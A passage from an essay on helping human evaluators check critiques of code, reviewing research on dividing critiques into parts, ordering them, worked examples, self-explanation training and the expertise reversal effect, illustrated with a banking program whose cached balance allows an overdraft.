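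Programmers have tried a different kind of division, separating unrelated changes that arrive together. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase and colleagues (2019) had 28 professional developers and students review about 100 lines of changes to a small arcade game. The changes gave one of the enemies a new way of moving and reorganised some existing code. Half the participants received the changes as one package, and half received them as two, one for each purpose. The researchers had planted three defects.

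| Total for 14 reviewers | One package | Two packages |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found (of 42 possible) | 20 | 17 |
| Reports of defects that did not exist | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes |

Only the difference in mistaken reports was statistically significant. It rests on seven comments, and the researchers ran several tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, it matters to evaluators, who also have to avoid seeing flaws that aren't there. In one mistaken report, a reviewer complained that only one class used a certain method, when other classes used it too. Screen recordings showed that reviewers with the single package generally explored the surrounding code less. Perhaps the smaller packages left reviewers more attention for that code.

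Dividing the changes may also have slowed people down. Among the six people in each group who found a second defect, the median time to find it was 375 seconds with two packages and 222 with one. That difference wasn't significant either, but di Biase and colleagues suspect that people lost time closing one package and getting to know another. An evaluator might lose time in the same way when moving between unrelated criticisms, which is a reason to keep all the parts of one criticism together.

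Each independent complaint in a critique should get its own verdict. If a critique says that the program mishandles stale balances and that its error messages are misleading, a single verdict on both will be hard to interpret when only one complaint is right.

A much stricter form of division gave discouraging results. A research team that overlapped with Baum's gave the three jEdit changes from his code-review experiment to 70 developers at an outsourcing company in India, most of whom rarely reviewed code. One group had no help, and another had an 18-item checklist beside the code. A third had a guided checklist, which presented the same questions about one class or method at a time, highlighted the relevant code, and required people to tick off each item before moving on.

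Nobody did well. The 67 developers whose results the team analysed found on average 12.5% of the defects in the small change, and 7.5% and 2.4% in the two large ones. Baum's participants had done far better. With so few defects found, the comparisons between groups are shaky, and they point in different directions:

- In the small change, users of the guided checklist found more defects than people without help, but the link vanished when the researchers allowed for reported load, stress and working hours.
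- In one of the large changes, they found fewer, although this result met only a loose standard of significance.
- In the other large change, the ordinary checklist went with finding defects faster and with lower reported load.

People with the guided checklist also took about half an hour longer on average. The researchers think it took away too much freedom, which may not matter in a short review but becomes a burden in a long one. This fits the evidence on segmenting reasonably well, since breaks help mostly by showing where the boundaries are, and a reader can use a boundary without being forced to stop there. For a critique, I think this favors headings and separate results on a page that the evaluator can move around freely.

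Most surprisingly, developers who reported a higher load did better on the small change. The questionnaire asked both how demanding the task was and how much effort the person had put in, so some people may have scored higher because they tried harder. Low load is therefore not a goal in itself, since an evaluator who reports that a critique was effortless may have understood it easily or may not have checked it.

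### What to put first

The order of a critique's parts matters because people check what comes first more carefully. In an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, 106 participants reviewed code with one defect in the first file and an unrelated defect in the last. They were more likely to find the defect in the first file and spent less time on the last file.

The size of the effect is uncertain because two 2026 articles by Rahman, Codabux and Roy describe it differently. *Does Order Matter?* reports that people were 64% more likely to find the defect in the first file than the one in the last, while *Breaking the Alphabet* reports that they were 64% less likely to find the one in the last. If 20 people in 100 found the last defect, about 33 would have found the first according to *Does Order Matter?* and about 56 according to *Breaking the Alphabet*.

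Both articles also report new evidence, though not from experiments. *Does Order Matter?* covers 330,343 sets of code changes from 182 open-source projects. Review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically, and the researchers looked at whether each file later needed a bug fix. Of the files listed first, 56.7% did, compared with 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. The difference is small, and position may not have caused it, since only a very large change has a thirtieth file. With each additional file in a change, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7%. Files with more comments were no less likely to need a fix later, so comments are a poor sign of careful checking.

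*Breaking the Alphabet* reports a survey of 1,355 developers, of whom only 10.2% thought alphabetical order was the best order for files in a review. Nearly two thirds worried that it might make them miss bugs, and many wanted tools that group files by how they depend on one another. The survey doesn't show whether reviewers would find more defects with such grouping. Baum's experiment tested something close to this but was too small to settle the question.

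The evidence favours putting the most doubtful part of a critique as early as the argument allows. One false result can defeat the whole argument, so it makes sense to look for it while attention is fresh. In the stale-balance critique, parts A and B can come in either order, but C needs A, and D needs both B and C. Part A should probably come first, because many programs do update the cache after a withdrawal. If several evaluators read the same critique, half could start with B so that the same part doesn't always get the least attention.

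Mathematicians can arrange an argument more thoroughly by writing a structured proof, which Uri Leron proposed in *Structuring Mathematical Proofs* (1983). The top level gives the overall argument in a few statements. The proof of each statement comes a level below, and may itself have levels beneath it. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport developed a stricter version with numbered steps, which he set out in *How to Write a Proof* (1995). He recalls expanding a half-page textbook proof for a class and discovering, five pages in, that it was wrong. Some twenty years later he reread the original and saw nothing wrong with it, but when he started rewriting it as a structured proof, he found the error again within minutes.

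Lamport found the error while writing the steps out, so his experience is better evidence about preparing a critique than about reading one. It suggests that preparing the parts also tests the critique. If the preparer can't say which facts yield result C, the critique may fail at that step.

The top level of the stale-balance critique would be the claim that the account can fall to minus 30 because the routine relies on the cache (B) and the cache can show 100 when the account holds only 20 (C). Part A would go below C as one of the reasons for it. An evaluator can then start by asking whether B and C, if true, would produce the overdraft, and skip A if they wouldn't. An evaluator who reads the parts in order from A to D reaches that question only at the end, after doing most of the work.

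The drawback is that the evaluator reads the critic's conclusion before any of the evidence. Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on an AI assistant when they saw its explanation and verdict, and a confident summary at the top could have a similar effect. Writing the top level as a question, such as "Would B and C together allow an overdraft?", may reduce this risk.

### Flaws that lie between the parts

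Dividing a critique can also hide a mistake in it. Suppose the banking program has two caches, and the critic has confused them. One supplies the balance on the customer's screen and refreshes every five seconds. The other serves the transfer routine, and every withdrawal updates it immediately. An evaluator who checks part A against the code for the screen will find that withdrawals don't update "the cache", and one who checks part B will find that the transfer routine does read "the cache". Both parts look true, but the critique is wrong because the transfer routine reads the cache that withdrawals do update.

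This is a delocalised defect in the critique itself, since finding it requires comparing two parts. Baum's study suggests that working memory matters specifically for finding such defects. Dividing the text makes the comparison less likely, because an evaluator who has marked A as true and carried it forward as one chunk no longer has its details in mind when B comes up. Splitting the parts between two evaluators would be worse, because neither would see both pieces of code.

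The joining step at the end guards against this if it asks for more than arithmetic. In part D, the evaluator should answer three questions before giving a verdict:

- Do the parts mean the same thing by the same word? Here, the evaluator would compare the name of the cache in the two pieces of code.
- Can all the conditions hold at once? The withdrawal and the transfer request must fall within the same five seconds.
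- Does anything else in the program intervene, such as a rule against negative balances?

These questions add to the load of part D, which already combines three items. The total stays manageable if the evaluator takes the questions one at a time, with the earlier results printed alongside. The evaluator also needs to be able to reopen an earlier part and change its verdict, which the students in Zhou and colleagues' experiment couldn't do after submitting an answer. With the two caches, the evaluator has no reason to doubt result A until the joining step.

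No experiment seems to have tested a joining step, in which the evaluator checks that the parts of a critique fit together. Coming last is a weakness of this step, because people tend to pay less attention to the last file in a review. Asking for a separate written answer to each of the step's questions makes the step harder to skip. It also lets the people running the session see whether an evaluator who accepted every part did this check.

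## Preparing the evaluator with worked examples

A novice may be able to build a rough version of the experienced programmer's schema for stale copies by spending a few minutes studying a simpler case of the same flaw before reading the stale-balance critique. Education researchers call a problem shown with its full solution a worked example. They have tested worked examples mostly on students learning school subjects, especially mathematics.

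### Why studying a solution helps

Someone solving an unfamiliar problem has to search for a solution by comparing what they have with what they want, trying a step, and going back if it leads nowhere. This search uses up working memory, as it did in Sweller's number puzzles. Someone studying a written solution doesn't have to search, and can use that capacity to see which step suits which features of the problem. Learners who study solutions often do better afterwards than those who practise solving problems themselves, which psychologists call the worked example effect.

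Sweller and Graham Cooper published the classic experiments in 1985. School students practised rearranging algebraic equations. One group solved all of them, while the other got the equations in pairs, studied a written solution to the first of each pair and solved the second. The students with the solutions finished practising much sooner. They then solved similar test equations faster and with fewer mistakes. Both advantages disappeared when the test equations had a different structure, and Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners had picked up a few specific schemas, not the general rules of algebra.

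The effect has held up fairly well in mathematics. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) covers 181 effect sizes from 55 studies in 43 articles. The average benefit was 0.48 standard deviations, so the average student who had worked examples did better than about 68% of those who didn't. Examples helped both students learning a skill for the first time and students practising one.

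Evaluators have less searching to do than these students because the critique gives the location of the flaw. They still have to find reasons the critique might be wrong, and a novice may not think to look for a safeguard such as a database rule against negative balances. A worked example for evaluators should therefore show someone checking a critique, since an explanation of the flaw alone would prepare them to understand the real critique but not to test it.

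### Examples of other people's mistakes

A solved case of this sort contains a flawed program, so part of it is an erroneous example, or a worked example with a mistake in it. Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025), in *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers that compared such examples with correct ones or with problem solving. Erroneous examples had a statistically significant benefit of only 0.136 standard deviations, enough to put the average learner ahead of about 55% of the comparison group. Barbieri and colleagues found that students benefited more from correct examples alone than from incorrect ones, either alone or mixed with correct ones.

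These results may understate how much an evaluator learns from incorrect examples. A student learning to solve equations mainly needs the right method, but an evaluator has to recognise wrong ones. A solved case can also serve as both a correct and an incorrect example, because it includes a wrong program and a correct record of how someone checked it.

What learners do with a mistake seems to matter more than seeing it. Alemdag and colleagues found that erroneous examples helped more when learners received an explanation of the error or a prompt to explain it themselves. Without an explanation, a learner can see that a step is wrong and not know why. A critique supplies the explanation, but an evaluator can't simply accept it.

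The evidence on asking people to explain material to themselves is mixed. In Barbieri and colleagues' analysis, worked examples with self-explanation prompts helped less than those without. The researchers guessed that students' explanations were often poor, according to the teaching site Learning and the Brain. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), which summarises an earlier meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues, reports a benefit of 0.79 standard deviations when people explained a text they were studying and 0.36 when they explained worked examples. The larger figure may be closer for a critique, since it is a text, but a solved case is a worked example, for which the benefit is modest.

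Prompts need more careful wording for evaluators than for students. The University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary of a 2025 review of 40 studies, suggests asking learners "Why is this step wrong?" and how they would fix it. That works when the teacher knows the step is wrong. But an evaluator who gets used to answering that question will find it easy to explain flaws that don't exist. Asking "Is this step wrong, and how do you know?" lets the evaluator answer yes or no.

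### Training people to explain a proof to themselves

Mathematicians have tried a more general preparation that teaches a way of reading instead of a type of problem. In Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014), *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, students learned to stop after each line of a proof and ask whether they understood its ideas, why the proof used them, and how those ideas connected to earlier lines or to what they already knew. The training also included an example and a practice proof, but no feedback.

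In the first experiment, half of the 76 mathematics undergraduates took this training, which lasted about 20 minutes. The others spent about 17 minutes reading about the history of right-angled triangles. Everyone then read a proof that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4*k* + 3, went through it again aloud, line by line, and took a written test with the proof still in front of them. The trained students averaged 18.2 points out of 28 and the others 14.2, a difference of 0.95 standard deviations that remained after the researchers allowed for time spent on the proof. Trained students also gave more real explanations, 11.5 against 5.8, and made fewer comments such as "OK, this makes sense".

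A second experiment, with usable data from 28 students, tracked eye movements. After the training, the students' gaze moved between lines more often, as professional mathematicians' does, and they looked longer at each point. The third experiment gave 107 first-year students a 15-minute booklet during ordinary lectures. The benefit was 0.41 standard deviations immediately afterwards and 0.35 on a different proof 20 days later. These smaller figures are probably the better guide to what a busy evaluation session could achieve.

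Hodds and colleagues cite an experiment that changed the text instead of preparing the reader. It used Leron's structured proofs, which put the overall argument first. Students who read them summarised the main ideas better but did slightly, though not significantly, worse on other aspects of comprehension. Preparing the reader may help more than rearranging the argument, and one lesson can be used for many critiques.

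The three experiments tested how well students understood correct proofs, and none asked them to find an error. Selden and Selden (2003) call reading a proof to decide whether it is correct "validation", and describe it as often much longer and more complex than the proof. Hodds and colleagues think students miss errors mainly because they read carelessly. They cite work by Keith Weber in which students rarely spent more than two minutes evaluating an argument, and some accepted arguments they had found a flaw in. If carelessness is the main cause, the training should help with validation too. That's a reasonable guess, but careful readers who explain every line to themselves could also convince themselves that a bad argument is sound.

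### A procedure for the session

For the stale-balance critique, a simpler case might come from a public library. Its website keeps a copy of the catalogue, which it makes every night at midnight. The critique says that the reservation page can promise a reader a book that someone borrowed that morning. The preparer shows the critique together with a record of how somebody checked it:

1. The reservation routine reads the midnight copy. The code confirms this.
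2. Lending a book changes the main catalogue and leaves the copy alone. The code confirms this too.
3. Nothing looks at the main catalogue before the website confirms a reservation. A search of the routine finds no such step.
4. The critique is correct.

The evaluator only has to combine two facts to see the problem, with no sums or five-second intervals. As in the bank example, a program makes a decision from a copy that the relevant event doesn't update. It's worth telling the evaluator that the library and the bank share this structure, since a novice may not notice, and Sweller and Cooper's students gained nothing on problems with a different structure.

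Next, the evaluator explains the case in a few written sentences. The preparer could ask why the reservation goes wrong and what change to the program would have made the critique mistaken. According to Loughborough University's guide to the training materials from the proof experiments, the materials teach students to tell explanations from paraphrases and from comments on their own understanding. By the same test, "The page still offers the book because a loan doesn't change the copy" is an explanation because it connects two facts, while "The page shows old information" only repeats the critique. A good answer to the second question might be that the critique would be mistaken if the lending routine also updated the copy. After the evaluator answers, the preparer can show a model answer so that a misunderstanding doesn't carry over into the next case.

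The evaluator then gets a partly completed case. Teachers often move learners from studying solutions to solving problems by leaving out more of the solution each time. According to a University of Delaware account, Barbieri and colleagues' analysis confirms earlier advice to alternate worked examples with problems. In the library, the preparer could fill in the first two checks and leave the third check and the verdict to the evaluator.

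The partly completed case can also serve as a guard against seeing the flaw everywhere. The preparer changes one thing in the program so that the same critique is now wrong:

| | Solved case | Partly completed case | Real critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the program reads | Midnight copy of the catalogue | Midnight copy of the catalogue | Cached balance |
| What changes without updating the copy | A loan | A loan | A withdrawal, according to the critique |
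| Later check of the true record | None | Looks in the main catalogue before confirming | Evaluator must find out |
| Verdict | Critique is correct | Critique is mistaken | Evaluator must decide |

An evaluator who completes the second case learns that a critique's conclusion can be false even when its first two steps are true. For some evaluators, the preparer should put the mistaken critique in the solved case and the correct one in the partly completed case. Otherwise, evaluators may simply learn that the second critique is always wrong.

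The evaluator then reads the real critique, with the library cases still available to consult. Evaluators who already know about stale caches can skip this preparation, because examples become less useful as knowledge grows.

### Time and transfer

The library cases would probably take about ten minutes, in which Jain and colleagues' unaided raters could make about four judgements. For the scientists who assessed *Nature* papers and their reviews, ten minutes would add only about 4% to the time for each paper. Preparation is therefore easier to justify when critiques are long, or when several critiques in the same session involve the same kind of alleged flaw.

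Explaining takes time away from practice, and its advantage may disappear when total time is equal. *Practice Less, Explain More* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies where this happened. In its own experiment, 92 people recruited online each practised calculus for 60 minutes. One group wrote an explanation after every problem and got feedback from a language model. This group completed substantially fewer problems than people who wrote no explanations, but test scores afterwards didn't differ significantly.

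The group that practised explaining did do better in one respect. Some test questions asked whether a function had a well-defined slope at a point but withheld a fact needed to decide, so the right answer was "not enough information". On these questions, the group's explanations were 11.9 percentage points better than those of people who hadn't practised. An evaluator faces a similar problem when a critique never establishes that withdrawals don't change the cache. But the group's advantage in choosing the right answer wasn't statistically significant, so the evidence that practice improves verdicts is weak.

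Worked examples may also fail to transfer to other kinds of flaw. If the preparer teaches stale copies and the bank critique is wrong because the critic confused two caches, the library examples won't have prepared the evaluator for that. Covering every possible mistake would take up the whole session. It is probably sensible to use worked examples for the most common kind of flaw in a batch and rely on a general habit of explanation for the rest, since the proof training carried over to new proofs.

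### Seeing the taught flaw where it is absent

People who have just studied a flaw may look for it, which is useful if it's there. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders*, tested this by giving 85 developers one of two pieces of code, each with three planted bugs. Two of the bugs were of the same kind, and half the developers saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out one of those two. The comment in the first piece of code was about a kind of bug that reviewers seldom look for, a crash when the program receives a missing value, and the comment in the second was about a familiar kind, a wrong result in an unusual case.

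| Developers who found | With the comment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First code: the other missing-value bug | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| First code: the bug of a different kind | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Second code: the other unusual-case bug | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| Second code: the bug of a different kind | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

Only the first difference was statistically significant, and it was very large. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind people of things they would otherwise overlook and don't distract them from other bugs. The claim about distraction is less secure. In the first piece of code, 67% of those who saw the comment found the different bug, compared with 82% of those who didn't, and with so few people the result is compatible with either a serious loss or none.

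A bigger gap for evaluators is that the experiment can't show whether the comment would have led anyone to report a bug that wasn't there. Both pieces of code did contain another bug of the kind the comment described, and the researchers compared only how often people found the planted bugs.

Suppose an evaluator accepts 70% of correct critiques and 30% of mistaken ones. Seeing a solved case then makes the evaluator readier to accept critiques but no better at telling correct ones from mistaken ones. Under the standard signal detection model, the evaluator would now accept about 80% of correct critiques and 41% of mistaken ones. If 80 of 100 critiques are correct, right verdicts rise from 70 to about 75, so the preparation looks successful even though the evaluator has not learned to check critiques any better. If only 50 are correct, right verdicts fall slightly, from 70 to about 69.

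*Beyond Belief* (2026) measured the two effects separately in language models that judged whether to believe false information. Most of the warnings and examples tested shifted the models' readiness to believe more than their ability to tell true from false. In one model, a set of generated examples reduced that ability. People may well react differently, but the same two effects are worth measuring in them.

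The mistaken critique in the partly completed library case is meant to teach evaluators to tell a harmful stale copy from a harmless one. No study seems to have tested such matched examples on people who check critiques. The nearest evidence suggests showing the two cases one after the other, as in the procedure above. In *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude*, students who compared incorrect and correct examples directly learned no more than students who studied them in sequence, and in one case some learned less.

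The guard could also make evaluators too skeptical. If one of two practice critiques is wrong, they may expect half of the real ones to be wrong, which would be far too many for critiques like those of the *Nature* papers. The preparer should tell them that the practice cases don't reflect how often real critiques are wrong.

Anyone who runs sessions regularly could test the guard without much extra work. Half the evaluators, chosen at random, would practise on two correct critiques and the other half on the matched pair. Both groups would then judge critiques that the organisers already know to be right or wrong, including several that wrongly allege the taught flaw. If the guard works, the second group should accept fewer of those and about as many of the correct ones.

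## Fitting the explanation to what the evaluator knows

To follow the stale-balance critique, a novice needs to be told what a cache is and why a withdrawal can leave it out of date. An experienced programmer doesn't need this explanation and may do worse with it. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect, in which help that benefits novices stops helping people who know more, or even harms them.

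Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains the effect in terms of schemas, which guide a person's attention and next steps. A novice who lacks the schema can use an explanation instead, but with neither has to resort to trial and error. Someone who has the schema and also gets the explanation must work out how the two fit together, which takes up working memory.

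Suppose the critique explains that a cache keeps its old value until the next refresh. A novice learns what a cache does. An experienced programmer knows that some caches also update whenever the original changes, and has to decide whether the sentence describes this particular cache or only loosely defines caches in general.

Information a reader doesn't need can also reduce learning, a related finding called the redundancy effect. Castro-Alonso and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment by Chandler and Sweller, in which students studied how blood flows through the heart, lungs and body. The diagram made sense without the text, and students learned best from the diagram alone. Students given both learned more when the text was separate from the diagram, presumably because they could ignore it. The text in that experiment repeated what was already on the page, whereas in the expertise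 reversal effect the explanation repeats what the reader already knows, so the same sentence can be essential for one evaluator and redundant for another.

### Experiments in which the advantage reversed

In an experiment that Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller published in 1998, some trainees studied electrical wiring diagrams with explanations written into them, and others studied the diagrams alone. On a fault-finding test, beginners with the explanations scored 1.89 standard deviations higher, which put the average one ahead of about 97% of those without. Everyone then went through the same intensive training, and the explanations gradually became less helpful. By the end, trainees who had only the diagrams scored 0.88 standard deviations higher and rated the material as easier.

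Most other studies of the effect compare two groups of people, who may differ in more than their knowledge. Kalyuga's team brought novices closer to being experts, so differences in ability or interest are less likely to explain the result. But neither comparison included more than 30 people, and finding faults is a different task from checking a critique.

A 2025 meta-analysis of the effect by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 176 effect sizes from 60 studies, according to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more help, by 0.505 standard deviations, which means the average novice with more help outscored about 69% of novices with less. Learners with a lot of prior knowledge did better with less help, by 0.428 standard deviations, so the average knowledgeable learner with less help outscored about 67% of those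 with more. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Few of the studies took place in primary schools.

Malamed, in *Novice Versus Expert Design Strategies*, reports 5,924 participants and adds that helping novices had a stronger effect than withholding help from experts. If everyone has to read the same version of a critique, then taking the two averages at face value, the detailed version is better when more than about 46% of readers are novices. The threshold for evaluators is probably lower, because a novice who doesn't understand a term may be unable to check anything, while an expert who reads an unnecessary definition loses a little time and attention.

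### Who counts as an expert

Kalyuga uses "expert" for anyone who can perform a narrow class of tasks fluently, so even preschool children could be experts at folding paper. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* likewise says that the word usually refers to a learner's relative position on a scale from low to high knowledge. Three of the comparisons in Kalyuga's review give an idea of the range of effects, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means that the extra help was beneficial.

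| Extra help | Novices | "Experts" | Effect on novices | Effect on "experts" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations inside wiring diagrams | Trainees at the start | Trainees after intensive training | 1.89 | −0.88 |
| Definitions directly above difficult words, instead of in a glossary at the end | Fifth-grade pupils | University students | 0.30 | −0.53 |
| Worked solutions in coordinate geometry | Lower-scoring half of a group of high school students | Higher-scoring half | 1.20 | −0.36 |

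None of these experts was a professional. The reversal could be larger for a programmer with twenty years' experience, who has far richer schemas than a trainee, or smaller, because that programmer is also well practiced at skipping paragraphs.

Even evaluators who know the subject may need extra help when the material is very complex. In a study by Lee and colleagues that Kalyuga describes, middle-school students used a computer simulation of how gases behave. Some versions added pictures to the words and numbers, such as burners representing temperature. The pictures helped novices and hindered students who knew more science when the lesson covered two properties of the gas at a time, but they helped both groups when it covered temperature, pressure and volume together. If a step in a critique combines four facts, it is probably best to give every evaluator the detail for that step, or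 to split it.

### Load, motivation and active reading

Besides extra load, lower motivation is a possible reason for the reversal. People tend to be more motivated when they have some control over what they do, and Learning and the Brain suggests that too much support can take away that sense of control from someone who already knows the basics. Kalyuga reports that in several studies knowledgeable learners rated the briefer versions as less demanding, which favours the load explanation, although a bored or irritated reader might give similar ratings. He also thinks the load itself may discourage people and so make the effect stronger. Letting the reader decide whether to open an explanation should help with both load and motivation, so whoever prepares a critique doesn't have to settle which one causes the reversal.

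The reversal may also be weaker among evaluators than among students. Students mostly waste effort when they compare a correct explanation with what they already know, but evaluators have to make that comparison because a mismatch may be the first sign that the critique is wrong. An experienced programmer who reads that withdrawals don't change the cache might find this odd for a program that handles money, and then discover that the critic has confused two caches. So it seems unwise to remove all the detail from an expert's version.

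A third explanation of the reversal, which leads to different advice, is that knowledgeable readers learn more when a text leaves some of the connections for them to make. Danielle McNamara, Eileen Kintsch and colleagues argued this in 1996. They varied the coherence of science texts, or how explicitly the texts linked their ideas. A writer can raise coherence by replacing "it" with the name of the thing, adding background, or explaining how a new idea relates to a familiar one.

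In their second experiment, students read one of four versions of a text. Kalyuga recounts that greater coherence helped both knowledgeable students and novices answer questions about what the text stated. On questions that required solving problems or drawing inferences, novices still benefited from the extra explanation, but knowledgeable students did better with the least coherent version. Editing Research's *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing* (2022) quotes the researchers' complaint that "overly explicit writing is not only annoying" but stops readers from thinking actively about the content.

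Long, Wilson and colleagues (2006) point out in *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition* that McNamara's own studies had inconsistent results on how coherence affects deeper understanding. Sometimes coherence made no difference, sometimes it mattered only to knowledgeable readers, and sometimes its advantage fully reversed.

Long and colleagues gave students summaries of *Star Trek* episodes, with or without background such as each character's job. They then showed the students sentences from the summaries and asked which they vividly remembered reading. Students who knew the series well remembered 90% of the sentences if they had read the sparse versions and 61% if they had read the fuller ones. Students who knew little about it remembered 54% and 53%, respectively. A second experiment with a different memory test showed the same pattern, though the difference was smaller.

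One of their explanations is that a sentence can remind the reader of the original episode, and the reader later remembers having that thought. Connecting the text to something outside it helps memory, but it also creates a risk for an evaluator. If a critique doesn't say whether withdrawals update the cache, an experienced programmer may assume that this program does what programs usually do, without checking.

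McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect*, used a test that was somewhat closer to evaluation. It required 511 high school students to evaluate and combine several sources on either ecosystems or women's suffrage. McNamara was a member of the team, but this time the reversal didn't appear:

| Average score | More coherent texts | Less coherent texts |
|---|---|---|
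| Ecosystems | 46.1% | 45.3% |
| Women's suffrage | 33.9% | 34.4% |

Students' prior knowledge of the subject did not significantly change the effect of coherence. The researchers suggest that their edits may not have affected the parts of the texts that mattered for the questions, or that guidance built into the test made up for the gaps. They also cite an earlier study by O'Reilly and McNamara, which found that a coherent text can be better even for knowledgeable readers if they read strategically.

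Because the evidence is so mixed, leaving out the links between the facts in a critique has little benefit. Evaluators need those links to test the argument, however much they already know. Definitions and background are safer to leave out for evaluators who know them.

### A short test on the concepts in the critique

The person preparing the session first has to find out what each evaluator knows. Job titles and years of experience are poor guides because the relevant knowledge is so specific. A few questions on the concepts that the critique uses would be better, and for the stale-balance critique three might be enough:

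1. A weather website copies the temperature from a sensor every hour, on the hour. At 2:20 the sensor's reading changes from 10 degrees to 15. What does the website show at 2:30? (10 degrees.)
2. The website uses its copy to decide whether to send out frost warnings. What would you look up to find out whether a warning could be wrong? (Whether anything updates the copy early, or reads the sensor again before the warning goes out.)
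3. An account holds 60. A program approves payments of 50 and 30, comparing each with the figure of 60. What is the balance afterwards? (Minus 20.)

The first question tests whether the evaluator understands stale copies. The second is the hardest and probably the most useful, because it tests whether they know what would make such a critique wrong. The third tests whether they can see what follows from checking against an old figure. None of the three mentions banking caches, so the test doesn't teach the critique in advance.

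The questions ask people to apply an idea rather than define it. McCarthy and colleagues tested several kinds of prior knowledge. On ecosystems, conceptual knowledge, measured with questions that required students to apply what they knew, predicted comprehension best, followed by basic facts and then vocabulary. The order was less clear on women's suffrage, where vocabulary predicted comprehension about as well as conceptual knowledge. General reading skill no longer predicted scores on either topic after the researchers accounted for prior knowledge, so a reading test would be a poor substitute for these questions.

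How quickly an evaluator answers may also indicate what they know. Kalyuga describes skipping intermediate steps as a typical sign of expertise, and he and Sweller used a rapid test to sort the geometry students in the table above. An evaluator who answers the first question at once probably has the schema already. One who has to draw a timeline is probably still building it, so the preparer might leave the explanations open for that evaluator even if the answer is right.

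Learning and the Brain points out that no exact line separates low knowledge from high. Deciding which topics need a step-by-step explanation makes more sense than labeling people as novices or experts. An evaluator who gets only the first question wrong needs help with caches but not with how a program approves a payment. The same answers can show whether the evaluator should study worked examples before reading the critique.

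### A brief core with detail to open

The preparer then writes a core version that everyone reads, and adds to each step an explanation that the reader can open or close. The table below shows the stale-balance critique in this form. An expert sees the middle column, and a novice sees both columns.

| Step | Core version | Detail to open |
|---|---|---|
| A | The cache refreshes only every five seconds, and a withdrawal doesn't update it. | A cache is a stored copy that a program can read quickly. When the original changes, the copy keeps the old value until something updates it. |
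| B | The transfer routine approves any transfer that the cached balance covers. | Before moving money, the routine compares the amount with a balance. It takes that balance from the cache, not from the database, which holds the true figure. |
| C | A customer with 100 withdraws 80. Until the next refresh, the cache shows 100 and the account holds 20. | The withdrawal changes the database at once, from 100 to 20. The cache still has the figure from its last refresh, which came before the withdrawal. |
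| D | A transfer of 50 before that refresh goes through and leaves the account at minus 30. | The routine compares 50 with the cached 100 and approves the transfer. The true balance then goes from 20 to minus 30. |
| Safeguards | The database accepts negative balances, and nothing rechecks the true balance before the transfer. | Either safeguard would stop the overdraft, so the critique is wrong if the program has one. |

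The core is about 75 words, and the detail more than doubles that. The core contains every fact the conclusion depends on, including the five seconds, because an expert who never opens the detail would otherwise have to guess. The detail only defines terms and spells out reasoning. Each line of the core should also link to the code that would confirm it and use the cache's exact name from the code.

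The row on safeguards is partly for the expert, who is more likely to wonder about them, so an expert's version may need some information that a novice wouldn't think to ask for. If the critic never looked for safeguards, the critic should say so in that row.

If an evaluator did badly on the short test, the detailed explanations should be open from the start. Castro-Alonso and colleagues suggest that novices may learn better when a teacher arranges the material, and that experts may learn better when they manage it themselves, though they describe the results as mixed. This fits the experiment with definitions, where fifth-grade pupils understood more when the definitions were right above the words, and university students understood more when they could leave the glossary alone. A novice may also not realise that a familiar-looking word has a technical meaning, and so never open its explanation.

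For someone who did well, the detail should start collapsed. An expert who finds a line puzzling can expand the detail and see whether the critic's reasoning is what they had assumed.

### Specialists and skimming

A specialist can be a novice on a particular flaw. If a database engineer knows well how the bank records a withdrawal but knows little about caches, the preparer should leave step A open and close the rest.

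A specialist with a strong schema that doesn't apply is harder to help. Kalyuga warns that people save effort by relying on familiar knowledge even when it is wrong for the task. An engineer who has only worked on databases that reject negative balances might dismiss the overdraft as impossible. More explanation of caches won't help, but a link to the place where this database accepts a negative balance might. Kalyuga also cites Mayer's suggestion that experts have trouble when their own well-developed model conflicts with the one in front of them. An evaluator in that position should check the code, since either they or the critic could be mistaken about this program.

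Whether skimming leads experts into errors depends on what they skip. An experienced programmer can probably skip the definition of a cache without harm. But one who doesn't check the claim that withdrawals in this program leave the cache alone could easily reach a wrong verdict, especially if the claim is true of most programs and false of this one. The teaching experiments can't show how often this happens, because their explanations were correct and learners who skipped a step didn't miss a mistake. In Baum's code-review experiment, finding defects was linked more strongly to time spent than to regular practice, so experience may not make up for rushing.

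Evaluators given a shorter critique also shouldn't get proportionally less time, because an expert has less to read but as many facts to check as a novice. A simple precaution is to ask every evaluator to record which piece of code confirms or contradicts each line of the core. An expert can do this quickly after looking at the code, but not from memory of how such programs usually work.

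## Deciding when to stop adding detail

Even when the detail suits the reader, the writer of a critique has to decide how much is enough. Almost every step rests on something an evaluator could question, and another sentence can usually answer the question. But that sentence is also one more claim the evaluator has to read, check against the work and connect with the rest.

The stale-balance critique could be a single sentence: "The transfer routine can overdraw an account because it relies on an old balance." An evaluator who reads only that has to work out how the balance gets old, how long it stays old and why the routine doesn't detect this. If the critic adds that the cache refreshes every five seconds, the evaluator has less to guess but has to find the setting, confirm that it belongs to this cache, and remember that both of the customer's requests must fall within those five seconds.

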